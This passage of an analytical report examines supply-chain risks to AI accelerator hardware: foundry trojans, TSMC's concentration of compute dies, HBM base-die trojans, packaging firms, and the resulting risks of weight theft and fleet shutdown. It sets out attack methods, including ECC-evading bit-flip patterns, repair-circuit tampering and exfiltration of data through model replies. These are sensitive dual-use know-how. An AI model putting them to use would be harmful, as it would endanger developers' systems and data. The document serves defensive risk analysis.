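There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry adding a trojan to a customer's chip. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has reported widespread incidents in AI accelerators. They describe backdoors in military-grade FPGAs as documented, but the case behind that description is disputed.

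In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods examined an FPGA from Actel, which Microsemi had since bought. Using a sensitive side-channel method, they extracted a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions of the chip and gave access to protected data. Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. Other engineers thought the functions were probably left over from factory testing. The functions appeared to belong to the chip's own design, and the paper gave no evidence that a foundry had added anything, although early press reports blamed China.

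The finding still matters to a buyer because customers had used the chip for years without knowing about this way in, whatever its purpose. It shows that buyers have to trust the designer, but it provides very little evidence about foundries.

The lack of confirmed foundry trojans is weak evidence that none exist, since few buyers use methods that could find one, and a government that found one might keep it secret. It is still some evidence, and it fits the incentives. Attackers have easier ways into most computers, and a foundry caught altering chips could lose its customers.

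### Trusted foundries or zero trust

A buyer that can't fully check a chip can try to control who makes it. In 2004 the US Defense Department began its Trusted Foundry programme with IBM, which gave the department access to an American plant that followed its security rules. The department later accredited other suppliers, including mask makers and packaging firms.

The best reason for this policy is that the checks are weak. Dorschel and colleagues say that no defence is practical against a foundry that can alter a chip without restriction, so their study considers only an attacker who swaps cells. Warnecke and colleagues likewise conclude that security-critical AI accelerators need a trusted production facility. Vetting staff, restricting access to files and recording every change make an attack harder, even if nobody could later detect it in the silicon.

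But accreditation requires a suitable plant, and the department buys too few chips to sustain a leading-edge foundry by itself. IBM handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. If the department had used only accredited plants, it would have had to accept older chips. Accreditation also can't rule out a dishonest employee, and concentrating production in one trusted plant gives an attacker a single target.

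In 2020, defence officials announced a move to "zero trust", which means assuming that no foundry is safe and collecting evidence about the chips themselves. This lets the department buy from the most advanced plants, and it applies the same scrutiny to an insider at home as to a foreign supplier. But it works only if the evidence is good enough. Imaging comes fairly close to that standard for a 28 nm die of about one square millimetre, if the designer avoids look-alike cells. Nobody has published a comparable test of a reticle-sized 3 nm die.

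The two policies can be combined. Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with secure transfer of layout files, access controls and change logs, then removing look-alike cells from the design, testing electrically, and imaging samples where the stakes justify the cost. A GPU designer could do all of this and make an attack through its foundry much riskier. The designer would still have to trust the foundry, because changes to doping or wiring could go undetected. An AI developer without the layout file would also have to trust the designer's results.

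## Fabrication of accelerator dies

No published check could show that a whole modern accelerator die is free of tampering, so its designer has to trust the foundry. TSMC is the foundry for nearly every accelerator in frontier clusters. The table draws mainly on two market surveys, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). N3 is TSMC's family of 3 nm processes, which includes N3E and N3P.

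| Accelerator | Designer | Foundry | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Nvidia | TSMC | 4NP, part of the N5 family |
| Rubin | Nvidia | TSMC | N3P |
| TPU v7 | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | TSMC | N3E or N3P |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | TSMC | N3P |
| Instinct MI350 | AMD | TSMC | N3 |
| Instinct MI400 | AMD | TSMC | N2 for compute dies, N3 for others |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | TSMC | 3 nm |
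| MTIA 300 and later | Meta | TSMC | 3 nm, reportedly |
| OpenAI's first chips | OpenAI, with Broadcom | TSMC | 3 nm and 2 nm |
| Groq 3 | Nvidia | Samsung | 4 nm |

The two surveys disagree on the process used for TPU v7. Chiam and colleagues list N3E and Tom's Hardware lists N3P, but TSMC runs both. Blackwell, Rubin, the TPUs, Trainium and Instinct are built for both training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). Microsoft uses Maia 200 for inference, and Meta uses its MTIA chips for inference but trains its frontier models on Nvidia hardware.

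TSMC makes the host processors Nvidia Vera, Amazon Graviton5, Microsoft Cobalt 200 and, reportedly, Google Axion on its 3 nm (N3) process, while Intel makes its own, such as Clearwater Forest on its 18A process. Chiam and colleagues also list Nvidia's NVLink 6 switch among the N3 chips. TSMC therefore makes the compute dies, host processors and scale-up switches in a Vera Rubin rack.

### How much advanced capacity AI chips use

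Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value for their accelerators in 2025. They used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers, meaning those made on 3 to 5 nm processes. In a longer account of the method, Epoch AI gives slightly lower figures of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Nvidia alone accounted for 59% of CoWoS, 69% of HBM and 7% of logic.

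To estimate wafer demand, Epoch infers the number of accelerators sold from company revenue and adds chips still in stock. It then uses die sizes and typical failure rates to calculate how many wafers those chips needed. It estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a likely price per wafer. TSMC's 3 nm wafers brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each comes to about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of world capacity, the world made about 445,000.

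Epoch took that 90% share from analysts' estimates, which may also count older 7 nm capacity, and used 85% and 95% as low and high cases. The wafer price is also uncertain. Epoch's range of $17,000 to $22,000 per wafer implies that TSMC produced between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers that quarter. To combine these uncertainties, Epoch ran the calculation 10,000 times with different input values and reported 90% intervals.

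Some outside estimates agree well with the results. Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers were 4% to 13% above SemiAnalysis's in each quarter of 2025, and the research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the CoWoS figure depends on analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. Epoch leaves out Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Groq, so AI's total share of each input was probably somewhat higher than it estimated.

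The 12% describes how the world's advanced wafers are used, not who makes them, so it doesn't show that AI designers have many other foundries to choose from. Most of the other 88% went into products such as phones and PCs, and TSMC made most of those wafers too. Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers combined.

If TSMC has 90% of advanced capacity, the remaining 10% is about as many wafers as the four designers used in 2025. The designers couldn't simply move their chips there, because a layout uses one foundry's standard cells and follows its rules for wires and spacing. Switching foundries would require a new layout, new masks and a new round of testing. The rival plants also have their own customers.

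The low share gave AI chip designers room to grow inside TSMC by outbidding phone makers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips, including host processors and network chips, will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Moving a quarter of the phone makers' 2026 wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if there were enough memory and packaging. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, which may push some customers towards Samsung or Intel.

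### Accelerators from other foundries

The largest known exception is Groq 3, an inference chip that Samsung makes for Nvidia. *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026) estimates production at about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. The estimate comes from one trade publication, and neither company appears to have confirmed it.

If the estimate is right, the volume is significant. Epoch's figures imply that the four designers it covers used a little over 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, but AI production has grown since then. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), an IDC analysis, reports that TSMC is aiming for 165,000 3 nm wafers a month. If AI chips take just under 60% of those, Groq 3 uses about a tenth as many wafers as TSMC's 3 nm AI chips alone. The comparison is rough because the 165,000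 is a target and a wafer of one chip may do much more computing than a wafer of another.

Suppose a developer trains its models on Rubin, made by TSMC, and runs them on both Rubin and Groq 3, made by Samsung. As in the two-foundry fleet, an attacker has to compromise both foundries to shut down every accelerator, but either one is enough to steal weights held on both kinds of chip. Compromising TSMC is enough to stop training, because the Groq chips are not built for training. An attacker who can compromise Nvidia, which designs both chips, may not need to compromise either foundry.

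Tesla has a $16.5 billion agreement with Samsung, which Tom's Hardware links to AI6, one of two upcoming inference chips. Tom's Hardware also says that Tesla relies on Nvidia hardware for training. According to Chiam and colleagues, Tesla is preparing both AI5 and AI6 for production at Samsung and at TSMC. This shows that a designer with enough money can have a chip made at two foundries. An intruder would then have to alter two different layouts, or the circuit description from which Tesla makes both.

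Intel does not appear to manufacture any frontier accelerator in volume. Zeng reports only that leading American makers of high-performance chips have begun to evaluate Intel's 18A-P process. TSMC makes Intel's own Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors on its N3 process. Outside this group of suppliers, some Chinese clusters use Huawei accelerators made by the Chinese foundry SMIC.

### TSMC's plants

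TSMC operates many plants, so an attacker might have to compromise more than one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, much of the company's N5 and N3 capacity is at Fab 18 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, where four production units run each process. N2 production is starting in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, so AMD's MI400 compute dies will probably come from there.

TSMC's first plant in Arizona makes 4 nm chips. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* announced the first Blackwell wafer made there, and The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) names AMD and Broadcom among the site's other customers. I-Connect007 reported at the time of the announcement that the finished Blackwell dies would still go to Taiwan for packaging.

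TSMC is due to start moving equipment into its second Arizona plant in the last quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). It plans to begin 3 nm production there in the second half of 2027. Until then, Rubin's compute dies will have to come from Taiwan, and most will probably come from Fab 18. The industry's move to N3 has therefore made Fab 18 more important, just as Arizona has begun to make Blackwell. This may change later. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, says plants outside Taiwan could have about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. By 2030, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below could be in the United States.

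A single wafer may also pass through more than one plant. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC moves some processing steps to other plants to free up N3 lines. An intruder at any of these plants could interfere with the same die, although an intruder where only a few upper wiring layers are printed would have less opportunity than one where the transistors are made.

### Shared masks and shared recipes

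An attack through the layout depends less on where the plants are than on whether their masks come from the same prepared data. There appears to be no clear public account of whether Arizona gets its masks, or the data for them, from Taiwan.

TSMC's *Information Security* lists a security certificate for production in Tainan that covers "IP merge", mask data preparation and mask making, all of which happen before a wafer enters any plant. In IP merge, the foundry inserts licensed circuit blocks into a customer's layout. A change at that stage could go into every mask set made afterwards, including any sent abroad.

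TSMC also tries to make its plants work alike. Tom's Hardware describes a central control system called the Super Manufacturing Platform that gives plants the same process recipes, machine settings and measurements. TSMC has published few details, and part of that description is the writer's informed guess. The system reportedly covers all of TSMC's "GigaFab" sites. TSMC's *fab capacity* lists six GigaFabs, all in Taiwan, and counts Arizona separately, so the system may not yet control the plant there.

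An intruder who changed a recipe in a system shared by several plants could make chips at all of them slower or less reliable, but would probably ruin so many that TSMC would notice in its own tests. A recipe sets, for example, how long a machine etches a wafer, and it applies to every transistor exposed to that step. The intruder therefore couldn't use it to pick out a few transistors and build a trigger from them, which would require access to the layout or the masks.

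Tom's Hardware points out that spreading N2 across several plants protects customers from earthquakes, power cuts and contamination. Those accidents usually affect one site, whereas an altered layout would affect every plant that uses it, so a buyer who is well protected against lost production can still have very little protection against a trojan.

### Who can open a customer's design

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with each other, so it has strong commercial reasons to keep their files apart. It says it does this with controls on computer systems, controls on physical areas, and rules about who has authorization. In 2023 it passed security reviews by six customers. By February 2024, ten of its plants, including Fab 18's two main units, had certificates from Germany's information security agency at level EAL6, the second-highest of seven. The certificates cover a plant's procedures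 for handling sensitive products and don't establish that any particular die matches its drawing.

TSMC has not published who can edit a layout after it arrives or how many people must approve a change. These details would matter most to an AI developer, because inserting a trojan requires permission to edit the file or a way around the edit controls, whereas read access is enough to steal the design.

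A recent criminal case shows how access limits can fail. An engineer left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and wanted to help it win orders from TSMC. From August 2023, he got former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with his phone. According to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, a second engineer who had no right to use the relevant database borrowed the accounts and passwords of unsuspecting colleagues for about a year.

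A court sentenced the two men to ten and six years in prison. It also fined Tokyo Electron about $4.8 million, though the company stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found it involved as an organisation (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). The sentences became final in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*).

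The photographed files included secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process. Reports of the case don't mention customers' layouts, and photographing a screen is much easier than changing a layout unnoticed. But a borrowed login defeats any restriction on reading or editing that depends on knowing who the user is.

Foreign governments may also be interested in TSMC's staff. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Taiwanese prosecutors had charged a former deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for China. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with military links. The charge is so far unproven and again concerns copying.

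### One strong foundry or several weaker ones

One argument for relying on TSMC is that it has more to lose than a smaller foundry and more money to spend on security. The industry site SemiWiki says that TSMC has handled the confidential data of thousands of customers without leaks or misuse. The convictions don't quite contradict this, since the stolen process secrets were TSMC's own. But TSMC warns in its 2024 annual report that it can't guarantee immunity to a serious cyberattack, which could expose customers' proprietary information.

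Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising TSMC and an independent 10% chance of compromising a less careful foundry. A developer that uses only TSMC has a 2% risk of theft through its foundry and the same risk of a complete shutdown. If the second foundry makes half of the developer's accelerators and both halves run the same model, the risk of a complete shutdown falls to 0.2%, but the risk of theft rises to almost 12%.

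Replacing TSMC with two of the less careful foundries would carry the same risks as the earlier example, 19% for theft and 1% for a shutdown. If one skilled intruder could exploit the same gaps at both foundries, and this raised the shutdown risk to 5%, TSMC would be safer against both theft and shutdown. There is therefore a good case for using a single well-guarded foundry when theft is the main worry, but the case is less clear when the main worry is shutdown.

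Dividing work among departments could make a single chip manufacturer harder to compromise. An employee who prepares mask data may not know what a customer's circuit does, and other people inspect the masks and test the wafers. If an attacker needed help from several of these departments, compromising one company would involve some of the difficulty of compromising several.

However, the departments depend on each other. Mask inspectors normally compare a mask with the data it was made from, so they would catch a mistake in the mask but miss a change someone had already made to the data. The departments also share managers and computer systems. TSMC has one chief information security officer and one security organisation for the whole company. This helps it enforce the same standard everywhere, but an intruder in that organisation might be able to weaken several barriers at once.

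The plants in Taiwan are all under one government too. If it ordered TSMC to alter a chip and keep the order secret, internal compartments might slow the work, but the company's managers could assign people from every department to it. There is no evidence that Taiwan's government has done this, and such an order would put the island's most important industry at risk. The Arizona plant is under American law, but TSMC owns all of it. Its location might help against a Taiwanese order if American staff prepared and checked the mask data themselves, but would help very little if they received finished masks or prepared data from Taiwan. The American government could also put pressure on the Arizona plant without controlling the parent company, which gives an attacker who wants model weights another place to try.

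The number of separate targets at TSMC therefore depends on where the attacker gets in. A technician who can swap masks at one plant can reach only part of TSMC's output, and would need accomplices elsewhere to reach a whole fleet. For someone who can alter the layout before TSMC makes the masks, or a manager with authority over several departments, the company is a single point of trust. TSMC makes close to 100% of the compute dies in most fleets that train frontier models.

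## High-bandwidth memory and its base dies

The memory beside TSMC's compute dies comes from other firms. SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron supply almost all the HBM used outside China. What a malicious memory stack could do depends mainly on which of its dies the attacker altered.

### Storage dies and the base die

Each of the eight stacks in a Rubin GPU holds 36 gigabytes, typically in twelve DRAM dies of 3 gigabytes. A DRAM die consists mostly of capacitors that store the bits, plus circuits that select a row, amplify its signals and correct some errors. Memory makers use a process designed to pack in capacitors, and its transistors are poorly suited to complex logic. A trojan in one DRAM die would normally have access only to the data stored in that die, about 1% of the GPU's memory. The same masks print every DRAM die of a given design, so all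 twelve dies in a stack could carry the trojan, but each copy would still have access only to its own die's data.

The base die at the bottom of each stack carries all traffic between the stack and the processor, up to 2.75 terabytes per second in Rubin. It also contains circuits for testing and repairing the stack. A trojan in the base die could compare this traffic with a stored trigger and change the data returned to the processor. The processor has no other route to the stored data that it could use to check what it receives.

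Trusting the whole memory stack means trusting the memory maker and, if another company fabricates the base die, that company too.

### Shares of the three suppliers

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of HBM revenue:

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Third, 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
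| First, 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second, 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Most of this revenue came from HBM3E, the generation before the HBM4 in Rubin. Many analysts expected SK hynix to keep its lead in the new generation. In its outlook for 2026, SK hynix cited a UBS forecast that the company would supply about 70% of Rubin's HBM4. But TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that Samsung had been the first to complete validation of HBM4, and that a problem synchronising signals had delayed SK hynix's mass production to the third quarter.

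By mid-November 2026, Counterpoint had not published HBM shares for the third quarter, and the available estimates differ on which company led. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the research firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion. If Micron kept its 18% share, Samsung would have had about 44% of the market and SK hynix 38%. Bernstein based its estimates on Korean export statistics for the provinces where each firm produces HBM, which indicate revenue only indirectly.

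Samsung's own account suggests a smaller share. 조 reports in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* that Samsung told investors its HBM share had probably reached its share of all DRAM. Counterpoint put Samsung's DRAM share at 38% for the quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). With Micron at 18%, that would put SK hynix first with about 44%. Industry sources quoted by 조 also expected SK hynix to stay first.

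Samsung may overtake SK hynix in 2027. Counterpoint expects this, according to ITHome (2026), and a UBS forecast reported by 권 gives Samsung 41% of HBM capacity shipped that year and SK hynix 39%. Micron's role as a Rubin supplier is less certain. Zuhair, in *The Memory Industry Is at a Turning Point*, relayed a claim by SemiAnalysis that Rubin would not use Micron's HBM4 at all, but also a report that Micron was redesigning its base die for another attempt at qualification.

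A fleet bought over several years will probably contain HBM3E mostly from SK hynix and HBM4 with a larger share from Samsung. If a fleet matched the mid-2026 market and each GPU had only one brand of memory, an attacker would have to compromise all three suppliers to disable nearly every GPU, because SK hynix and Samsung together would reach only 83% of them. To spoil a training run in the same fleet, the attacker would need to compromise only one supplier, because training adds together results from many GPUs. Wrong values from the 18% of GPUs with Micron memory could enter the sums that all the others use.

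The same three firms also supply most of the ordinary DRAM attached to host processors. According to ITHome, each Vera processor can have 1.5 terabytes of it, so a rack can hold 54 terabytes alongside about 21 terabytes of HBM. An intruder at one memory maker may therefore be able to reach a developer's data through either kind of memory.

### Who makes the HBM4 base dies

Memory makers fabricated the base dies of earlier generations themselves. HBM4 needs faster logic, and the three suppliers have chosen different ways to get it:

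| Supplier | Maker of HBM4 base die | Plan for HBM4E, the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, probably 12 nm | TSMC, reportedly considering 3 nm |
| Samsung | Samsung's own foundry, 4 nm | Samsung's own foundry, 4 nm |
| Micron | Micron | TSMC |

Reports agree that TSMC makes SK hynix's base dies but disagree on the process. TechPowerUp (2024) gave 12 nm for the general-purpose version and 3 nm for a custom one, while The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC "Direct Production of HBM4 Base Die"* gave 7 nm as the expected process. According to the second report, TSMC makes the base die's transistors, vertical connections and wiring, and SK hynix then tests the wafers, assembles the stacks and tests them again. These tests, like those of compute dies, would probably miss a trojan with a rare trigger.

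Samsung does all of this itself. Its head of memory development confirmed the 4 nm process for HBM4 to reporters and said that HBM5 would move to 2 nm, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway*.

Reports conflict on the base die in Micron's HBM4. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Korean newspaper's claim in August that Micron was likely to follow SK hynix to TSMC for HBM4. Zuhair later described the base die as an internal design. Micron told investors in September 2025 that its HBM4 used an in-house base die and that TSMC would make the base dies for HBM4E. The newspaper's sources therefore seem to have been right about the move to TSMC but one generation early.

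TSMC's share of HBM4 base dies is roughly the same as SK hynix's share of HBM4 stacks. An attacker would have to compromise three manufacturers to put a trojan in every HBM4 base die of a fleet that used all three HBM brands.

### Error correction and repair

A malicious stack could do harm most easily by no longer returning data, which would disable the GPU. It could also return wrong values. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.01 turns it into about $3 \times 10^{36}$. A value that large would probably ruin the calculation and be noticed. Small changes that serve an attacker would be much harder to choose, because a GPU spreads its data across all eight stacks, so each base die handles only about an eighth of a large matrix.

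HBM has protection against accidental errors. Since HBM3, the DRAM dies have corrected some errors before sending data out. The accelerator's memory controller, which turns a program's requests into memory commands, usually adds a second layer. When it writes a word, it stores a few check bits calculated from that word, and when it reads the word back, it tests whether the word and its check bits still match. A common code corrects one wrong bit in a word and detects two.

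This gives little protection against a malicious base die, because the code has no secret key. Most such codes are linear. If $c$ and $e$ are both valid combinations of data and check bits, then $c \oplus e$, which flips the bits of $c$ wherever $e$ has a 1, is also valid. A trojan that always flipped bits in the pattern $e$ would therefore pass every check. With a code that corrects one error and detects two, the pattern must flip at least four bits, which is easy for a circuit with access to the whole word. The DRAM dies' own correction doesn't help, because it happens before the data reaches the base die.

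An attacker could also change data through the repair circuits. DRAM dies have spare rows, and stacks have spare vertical connections. The memory maker records faulty rows and connections during testing, and the stack then redirects requests to the spares. A trigger added to this mechanism could make a request for one row return another row's contents. The data and check bits would match, so the controller would accept them unless the check bits also covered the address.

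A better defence is to checksum the weights periodically and compare the result with the correct value. The stack receives much the same requests for these reads as for ordinary ones, so a trojan that altered the weights continuously would probably alter the checksum too. A trojan that was active only briefly could escape detection.

### From corruption to theft

An HBM stack can't send weights out of its package by itself, but GPU memory usually also holds the programs the GPU runs and its page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. A base die that replaced the right instructions could, in principle, make the GPU copy data to the network. Altering a page table could give an attacker's program access to another program's memory.

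This would make the base die more dangerous than a part that can only corrupt numbers, but the attack would be difficult. The trojan would have to recognise instructions or tables in a stream of data, possibly for software that doesn't exist yet. The trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, which replaced a model's parameters as they entered an accelerator, shows that changing data on this path can help an attacker. No published work appears to demonstrate that a real HBM stack can take over a GPU.

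An attacker might also try to get data out through a model's replies. The trojan would look for a marker in the attacker's message and then overwrite part of the reply in memory. If each token of the reply, roughly a short word, carried 2 bytes, stealing one terabyte of weights would take 500 billion tokens, while a 32-byte encryption key would take 16. Even if the trojan could find the right places in memory, this route would suit small secrets much better than whole models.

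Encrypting data on the compute die could prevent most of this, because the base die would handle only scrambled data and lack the key needed to read it or recognise a marker. The base die could still lose or damage data. To detect deliberate changes, the compute die would also need an authentication code (a checksum calculated with a secret key) and a way to detect when the stack returns an old value with its old code.

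Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, leave HBM unencrypted even in confidential-computing mode, which is meant to protect data from the machine's operator. That mode encrypts data travelling between the host and the GPU but treats the memory inside the package as trusted hardware. This is reasonable against someone who taps the wires on a board, but it doesn't protect against a memory supplier. Public descriptions are less clear about what Rubin does.

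### Nvidia's controller in the base die

In August 2026, Nvidia announced NVHBM, a form of HBM with Nvidia's own memory controller in the base die. In standard HBM, that controller is on the accelerator's compute die. Nvidia says that moving it, together with a smaller interface between the two dies, allows up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and cuts power use by 15%. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) describes it as custom HBM managed by Nvidia. *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026) notes that the chip designer Marvell proposed something similar in December 2024.

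Nvidia is offering NVHBM to companies that connect their own accelerators to its NVLink network, starting with Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs. Nvidia says its future GPUs will use the same technology. The Rubin racks already in production don't have it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*.

Nvidia announced that several memory makers would offer one standard implementation, but did not name a foundry. The claim that TSMC will make all the base dies comes from an 18 October report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily. According to Business Standard's account of that report, *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026), Nvidia asked Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to use TSMC's process, and Samsung agreed to have its NVHBM base dies made at 3 nm. Samsung plans to keep using its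 own foundry for standard HBM and for other customers' custom HBM.

Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the same newspaper and its unnamed sources. Two days later, *Samsung может поручить TSMC выпуск базовых кристаллов для памяти Nvidia* (2026) noted that no company had confirmed it.

The reported reasons are plausible. According to *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程* (張, 2026), memory made to the same design performs differently when each supplier makes the base die in its own way, and a common process would save Nvidia from validating each version separately. udn's *輝達HBM採用權王3奈米* also reports that more than 90% of TSMC's dies reportedly work. The plan also fits TSMC's earlier statements. According to Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden*, TSMC had described custom HBM4E base dies a year earlier, made on its N3P process with the controller inside.

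But TSMC is short of 3 nm capacity, and Samsung is reportedly considering making some NVHBM base dies itself if TSMC can't meet demand. In 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Nvidia wanted to design the base die and buy it from more than one source, partly to reduce TSMC's bargaining power. A second foundry may therefore still make some of the base dies.

### Three memory brands and one foundry

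If the October report is right, a fleet could use NVHBM from all three suppliers and TSMC would still have made every base die. {TSMC} would then be a minimal cut set for an attack through the base die, whereas the same attack on HBM4 from those suppliers requires compromising three manufacturers. {Nvidia} would be another minimal cut set, because its controller would be in every stack. Counting memory brands would not reveal either dependency. An attack through the DRAM dies or the assembly of the stacks would still require compromising all three suppliers.

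For an Nvidia GPU, the loss of independence matters less than it seems, because the developer must already trust Nvidia and TSMC for the compute die. NVHBM would remove Samsung's and Micron's logic plants from the places where an intruder could alter a base die. This would help against theft, which may require only one compromised part. A single design would also let Nvidia compare sample dies with one layout instead of a different one for each supplier.

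Amazon's accelerators would be affected more. A developer might divide its fleet between Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips so that no single designer's mistake or compromise reaches all of it. If both used NVHBM, an intruder who altered Nvidia's controller design could reach both parts of the fleet. Amazon hasn't said which chip will use NVHBM.

Moving the memory controller to the base die also affects encryption. If Nvidia put the encryption circuit in the controller, the DRAM dies would hold only encrypted data, but the base die would still handle the data unencrypted. To protect data from the base die, the compute die would have to encrypt it before sending it. In its announcements of NVHBM, Nvidia doesn't mention encryption or say which die will check for errors.

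## Packaging, assembly, substrates and final test

Packaging plants combine compute dies and HBM stacks. The firm that runs the plant handles every major part of the accelerator, which gives it opportunities to tamper that no single die maker has. But the silicon arrives finished, so the firm can add, swap or damage parts much more easily than it can change the circuits inside them.

### The two steps of CoWoS

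CoWoS has two steps, which different firms can carry out. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) defines chip on wafer as attaching the chips to the interposer, and wafer on substrate as bonding the interposer to the main substrate.

During the chip-on-wafer step, the packager has the compute dies, the HBM stacks and a wafer of interposers. It needs a map of the contacts on each part, the parts' dimensions, and the heat and pressure they can withstand, but it does not need the compute die's layout file. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, a 2022 review by Xi, Khan and colleagues at the University of Florida, points out that anyone along the supply chain can work out an interposer's connections by inspecting it. An intruder could learn from this which contacts lead to the memory, but very little about what the compute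 die does.

An intruder at this step could add a die, weaken the joints, or replace an HBM stack with an altered one. Replacing the compute die would require a forged copy, which only an advanced foundry could make. Laboratories can rewire a single die with a focused ion beam, but this is far too slow for thousands of dies.

In the wafer-on-substrate step, the packager receives processors and memory already joined. It needs the contact map for the underside of the interposer and a matching substrate. The wires between processor and memory are sealed inside the assembly, so an intruder can interfere mainly with the power supply and signals that leave the package. A firm that does only this step could still disable an accelerator, but it has much less access to the data than a firm that also joins the processors and memory.

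### Packaging beyond TSMC

TSMC used to keep the chip-on-wafer step in-house and send out much of the wafer-on-substrate work. That work goes to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), mainly Taiwan's ASE and SPIL and the American firm Amkor, all three under TSMC licences. TrendForce reported that TSMC later sent out some chip-on-wafer work too, mainly for products with simpler wiring layers. In August 2026, TrendForce relayed a Korean report that TSMC had decided to outsource considerably more chip-on-wafer work.

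Chips could also bypass TSMC's packaging business. According to TrendForce, ASE and SPIL are building their own chip-on-wafer lines with backing from customers such as AMD. TSMC would still fabricate the wafers, then ship them straight to ASE or SPIL for both packaging steps. Nvidia is providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS capacity at SPIL, according to one unnamed executive cited in a wire report carried by NDTV. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC has signed a 10-year agreement with Amkor to expand their work on advanced packaging in Arizona.

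TSMC's CoWoS packaging is in short supply. TrendForce put capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 130,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, and expected supply to fall about 20% short of demand in 2026. Nvidia had reportedly reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of the total. TrendForce also relayed investors' estimates of up to 220,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. TSMC already has ten advanced packaging facilities, and *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes the company's site in Chiayi county as becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

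The packagers are not fully independent of one another. SPIL belongs to ASE, so the two probably share some managers and systems. All three OSATs (ASE, SPIL and Amkor) also follow processes licensed from TSMC, so their plants may have the same weaknesses. Amkor is more independent of ASE than SPIL is, because it has a different owner and its headquarters are in a different country.

The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators will ship in 2027. udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that TSMC would package 85.8% of them, leaving about 3.7 million for other companies. One packaging process, CoWoS-L, would account for 54.6% of all shipments.

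Packaging of host processors would be spread across more companies. DIGITIMES expects both TSMC and the OSATs to package Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice, and Powertech, another Taiwanese firm, to start packaging Venice in the second half of 2027. Largely because of these two processors, it expects ASE, SPIL and Amkor to need 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like capacity in 2027. That is 5.5 times the 2026 figure, but a little over a fifth of the 2.165 million wafers it forecasts for TSMC.

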